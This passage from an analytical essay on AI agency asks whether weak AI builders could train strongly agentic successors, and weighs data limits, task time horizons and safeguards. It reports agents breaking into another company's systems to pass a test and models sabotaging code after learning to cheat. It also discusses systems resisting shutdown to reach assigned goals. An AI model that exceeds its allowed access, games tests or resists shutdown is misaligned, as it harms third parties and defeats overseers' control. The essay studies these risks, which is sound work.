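A stronger reply, from Bengio and colleagues, is that almost any goal is easier to achieve if a system keeps running, gains resources and controls more of its surroundings. A system could therefore resist shutdown to achieve a harmless goal that somebody gave it. To do this, it would need to understand how shutdown would affect its plan, which Carlsmith calls *strategic awareness*. AlphaGo planned well but lacked this awareness because it modelled only the board. Language models learn about people, computers and companies from their training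 text, so it would be difficult to keep this knowledge from them.

In the Hugging Face incident, agents broke into another company's systems to pass a test, which shows that pursuing an assigned goal can be enough to cause serious harm. There is weaker evidence that a successor would keep a goal of its own against instructions. Some models sabotaged code after learning to cheat, but how far such behaviour spread varied greatly between models. Step 4 is therefore better supported when the harm comes from a system pursuing a task with determination than when it comes from a system with a lasting independent goal.

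### Tasks that cannot be repeated

The method may also work only for tasks that an agent can easily repeat and a grader can score. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026) that a task must be both checkable and "grindable", meaning that many copies of an agent can attempt it from the same starting point.

Patel's example is computer use, such as ordering an item from a website. Checking whether the order went through is easy, but he says models have improved more slowly at such tasks than at coding. One reason he gives is that a thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a code repository, whereas Amazon would block a thousand agents that practised on its checkout page. He acknowledges other causes, including a shortage of good visual training data.

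Developers can build copies of websites, and Patel expects rapid progress once models can build them accurately. But nobody can copy an election or a court case and run it a thousand times. Each one may take months to produce a result, and a single result does not show which of the agent's decisions mattered. Patel also estimates that models in training learn about a millionth as efficiently as a person.

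Training by trial and error can take too long to be practical when each attempt is long. R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million attempts. With 10,000 copies running at once, that many attempts would take about 110 days if each lasted five hours, but 530 years if each lasted a year. A method that needed far fewer attempts would shorten this, and much of the disagreement is therefore about how soon models will learn more efficiently.

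Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, told Transformer that he expects this problem to be solved fairly quickly. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, which shows that more efficient learning is possible. Davidson thinks an AI that quickly masters many digital fields will have found a general way to learn, and may then need only a little human data for physical work.

Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, replies that AI research itself depends on data that does not exist yet. Researchers need to design experiments, judge which ideas are promising and run huge computing clusters, and much of the knowledge involved is unwritten. He expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC recorded and narrated their work, gathering enough data to begin would take months and the first attempt would fail. Such delays could add several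 years.

Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, builds training environments for AI developers. He says the number of available experts, such as people skilled at attacking AI systems, limits this work. He has a commercial interest in that expertise, but Barber and Denain's interviewees also described quality as the main bottleneck.

Models' time horizons have grown from under two hours for OpenAI's o3 to nearly five for the later Claude Opus 4.5. This is good evidence of growing agency, but it does not settle the dispute. The measurements come mainly from software tasks, the kind that Patel expects models to learn. A time horizon is also the task length at which a model fails half the time, so a model would almost always fail a project of ten such tasks in a row unless something corrected its mistakes.

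The horizons also do not show how well training on short tasks prepares a model for longer ones, because developers seldom publish the length of their training tasks. Patel cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a model trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. Patel takes this as a sign that skill at short tasks may not carry over to long ones, but admits he may be reading too much into it. Amodei's remark is also about the length of a text, which is different from the length of a project.

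DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-32B both became better at using tools absent from their synthetic training tasks, which is some evidence of transfer. But this does not show whether such training would prepare an agent to run a business, where it cannot start again after a mistake. Patel calls this an open empirical question.

Agents could also learn from their real work. Patel estimates that AI companies use 30% to 50% of their computing to serve users, and thinks they waste most of what models could learn from this work. Deployed agents could pool their experience, like the cars in Drexler's fleet. The most useful information would then come from customers and events instead of a builder. This training would still not require a strongly agentic builder, but a developer could not speed it up simply by generating more tasks.

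### If the argument holds only for software

Weakly agentic builders would still be a serious concern if they could produce agents that handle long software projects but not agents that run businesses or election campaigns. Bengio and colleagues warn that limiting an AI to the internet restricts it less than it seems, since human hackers do great damage there and the head of an organisation can work entirely online. The Hugging Face attack also took place entirely through software.

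The boundary would probably also shift. Better coding agents could build copies of more applications, and Patel notes that rebuilding an application is itself good coding practice. Each new copy would make another kind of office work easier to repeat and score. But a copy of a shop's website would not include the shop's customers, so agents would still know little about how people react to a new product or a higher price.

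Progress in AI research would be uneven too. Software agents could write training code and run many experiments, but people would still supply unwritten knowledge, manage chip production and judge results that no test can score. If Reed is right, this would slow the development of more general agents by years, giving developers and governments more time to respond.

Developers would need to apply safeguards to the successor as well as the builder. Bengio and colleagues suggest limiting an agent to knowledge of one field and restricting the actions it can take and how far ahead it can plan. A developer could also test the successor at intervals during training to measure the length of the tasks it can complete, and pause when that length reaches a limit set in advance. Outsiders might have earlier warning of skills that require practice in the real world, because a company would have to record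 people at work or let its agents learn by dealing with real customers.
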